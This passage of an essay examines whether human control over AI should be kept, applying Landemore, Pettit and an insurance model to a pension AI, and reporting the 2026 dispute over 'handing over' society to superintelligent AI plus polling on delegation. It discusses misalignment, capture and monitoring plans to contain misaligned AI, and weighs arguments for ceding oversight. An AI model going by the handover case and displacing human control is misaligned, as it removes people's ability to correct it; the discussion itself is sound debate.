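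The political theorist Hélène Landemore disputes the idea that a few experts would govern better. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she relies partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, problem-solvers improve a solution step by step until they get stuck. Under several conditions, a random team can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places.

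- The problem is too hard for any one person to find the best answer every time.
- Everyone is reasonably competent at this kind of problem.
- Whatever answer the group has reached, someone can improve it unless it is already the best.
- The teams are fairly large, and the pool they come from is much larger.
- Everyone agrees about which answers are better.

Landemore argues that nobody can predict which points of view a country will need, so the safest way to have them all is to include everybody. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem proves very little, since its team of "the best" ends up as copies of a single problem-solver. Landemore's argument doesn't depend entirely on the theorem, because she also uses a simple fact about averages:

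(error of the average)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the forecasts

Suppose 60% of older workers would find jobs after the reform, and three members of parliament predict 40%, 55% and 88%. Their average prediction is 61%, which is one point off, while the best individual prediction is five points off. The squared error of the average is 1, which equals the average squared error of the individual predictions (403) minus their variance (402).

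Now suppose all three read the same AI briefing, which predicts 70%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their forecasts become 55%, 62.5% and 79%. Every member is closer to the truth, but their average has moved further from it, to 65.5%, which is 5.5 points out. Parliament could avoid this by collecting members' forecasts before showing them the AI's.

Landemore's reply to expert rule depends more than any other on how good the machines are. If an AI finds the best answer every time, the first condition fails and a diverse group has nothing to add. By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters were already roughly as good as the best people on short-term questions, and a developer can also run a varied team of AIs. Her argument is still strong where people know something that isn't in any data, such as what twenty years of working on roofs does to someone's knees. It can't settle disagreements about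 which answers are better, such as those about the value of retirement.

### Living at someone's mercy

Philip Pettit's objection to the twenty-year example would apply even if the AI knew everything. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. In a later book, Pettit uses the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Nora can do almost anything she wants, but only as long as her husband Torvald lets her. For Pettit, people are free when nobody has that kind of uncontrolled power over them, so that they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

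The contented pensioners may be in Nora's position. If the AI or its developer could halve their pensions and nobody could stop it, they depend on its goodwill, even if it never cuts them.

Whether a machine can dominate anyone is less clear. On Pettit's account only agents dominate, so a flood can ruin people without making them unfree in his sense. A pension AI with no will of its own might be more like the flood, but usually a company or minister can retrain it and would then have the master's power. If the AI counts as an agent, it has that power itself. A system that had no will and that nobody could alter might escape the objection, but people couldn't correct it either. Pettit's test in *On the People's Terms* (2012) is whether people control the power over them, so a machine locked into serving their interests would probably still fail.

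Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two other theorists of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so the mere power to interfere takes away very little freedom if it is extremely unlikely to be used. Pettit's defenders answer that Nora still has to keep Torvald happy. Pensioners wouldn't need to flatter an AI that treated everyone by the same rules, but a government might well avoid offending the company that runs the AI.

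### Control as insurance

If probability is what matters, control works like insurance. People keep it in case the system turns out to be misaligned, or in case someone captures it and uses it against them. A safeguard is then worth having if

p × L > k

where p is the yearly chance that the system fails in one of these ways, L the loss that the safeguard would prevent and k its yearly cost.

Suppose L is 10 billion. The team of 200 officials who decide pension claims without AI costs 12 million a year, so it is worth keeping if p is above 0.12%. Letting members overrule the AI is more expensive. If they sometimes pick worse packages and this costs 500 million a year, their power to overrule it is worth keeping only if p is above 5%.

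Suppose the yearly chance of misalignment is 4% and the chance of capture is 3%, so the total, p, is 7%. Both safeguards are worth having at that level. If researchers then establish beyond doubt that the AI is aligned, p falls to 3%. The officials are still worth 25 times their cost, but the insurance argument no longer supports letting members overrule the AI. Better alignment therefore removes the case for human control that requires large sacrifices well before it removes the case for ways of taking power back that require only small ones.

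Alignment could also make capture more likely, because an AI that faithfully does what its operator wants is more useful to anyone who takes control of it. Alignment protects the public only if the AI stays aligned with the public when its operator changes. The evidence of alignment must come from sources other than the AI and its developer.

According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, the writer Scott Alexander seems to favour letting a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it is aligned, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. A referendum could show whether voters agreed, but a permanent handover would also bind everyone born later.

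Someone with no doubts about the AI who would still refuse Alexander's offer must value control as more than insurance against the AI going wrong. Mill's, Estlund's and Pettit's objections would still apply, but they would be the only reasons left to refuse, and it is hard to say how many lost lives or how much poverty they would justify.

Refusing may also be hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that, except for not building superintelligent AI at all, every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would collapse. He discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan to use monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. The plan would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak knows of no good way to set one.

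### The dispute of November 2026

Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported for Axios on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She wrote that supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive far less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

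Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. But he also said there would be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, a view that goes beyond treating human control as insurance. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

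Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

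Amodei rejected the idea of a handover the same day. He said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and compared the question with old arguments for autocracy. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei thinks automating such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some of this automation to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to build more powerful AI by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

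Observers disagreed about the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and thought other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. Amodei's remark about life-critical decisions fits the denial if he meant tasks such as driving. His remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with it, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he presented it only as one possibility.

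His distinction holds for the examples he chose. A passenger picks the car's destination and soon knows whether it has arrived, and regulators can require trials before anyone sells a drug. The distinction is harder to apply to pensions. Deciding one roofer's claim is a task, but an AI that decides every claim by its own reading of "heavy work" is making a policy that could be worth 1.8 billion a year. Many such tasks together can therefore amount to governing, unless people set the rule the AI follows and can change it.

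In a statement on 30 November headed *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Requiring human control "always" goes further than keeping it only as insurance, since the requirement would apply even to an AI that everyone had good reason to trust.

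### What people say they would delegate

Most Americans seem to agree with Burnham. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 of them about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Teslo is a critic of handover, but the sample was meant to represent American adults. The answers don't rule out a simulate-and-execute arrangement, since humans would still formally make every major decision.

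Opinion varies by country and by the question asked. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm. 51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% of Spaniards, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% of Americans were against. Some of the support may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than confidence in algorithms.

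Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each considered nine tasks from different areas of life, such as travel, health and personal finance. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health and professional work. Those who trusted the AI more or expected to save money wanted more automation, and those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. When answering in their own words, many favoured letting the AI carry out much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say.

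These were personal decisions, and a holiday affects far fewer people than a pension law. Still, the preference is close to the division of labour that supporters of the simulate-and-execute arrangement propose. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier audit of 844 work tasks. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary, so people apparently want to keep some decisions that a machine could make alone.

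Estlund asks whether any qualified point of view could reject an arrangement, so popularity wouldn't satisfy him. People may also keep the final say without using it much. For example, Wheeler and colleagues imagine a woman called Maya, whose AI agent has drafted an email, rebooked a flight, found a forgotten subscription and suggested a recipe. She approves all four with a tap before she finishes her coffee.
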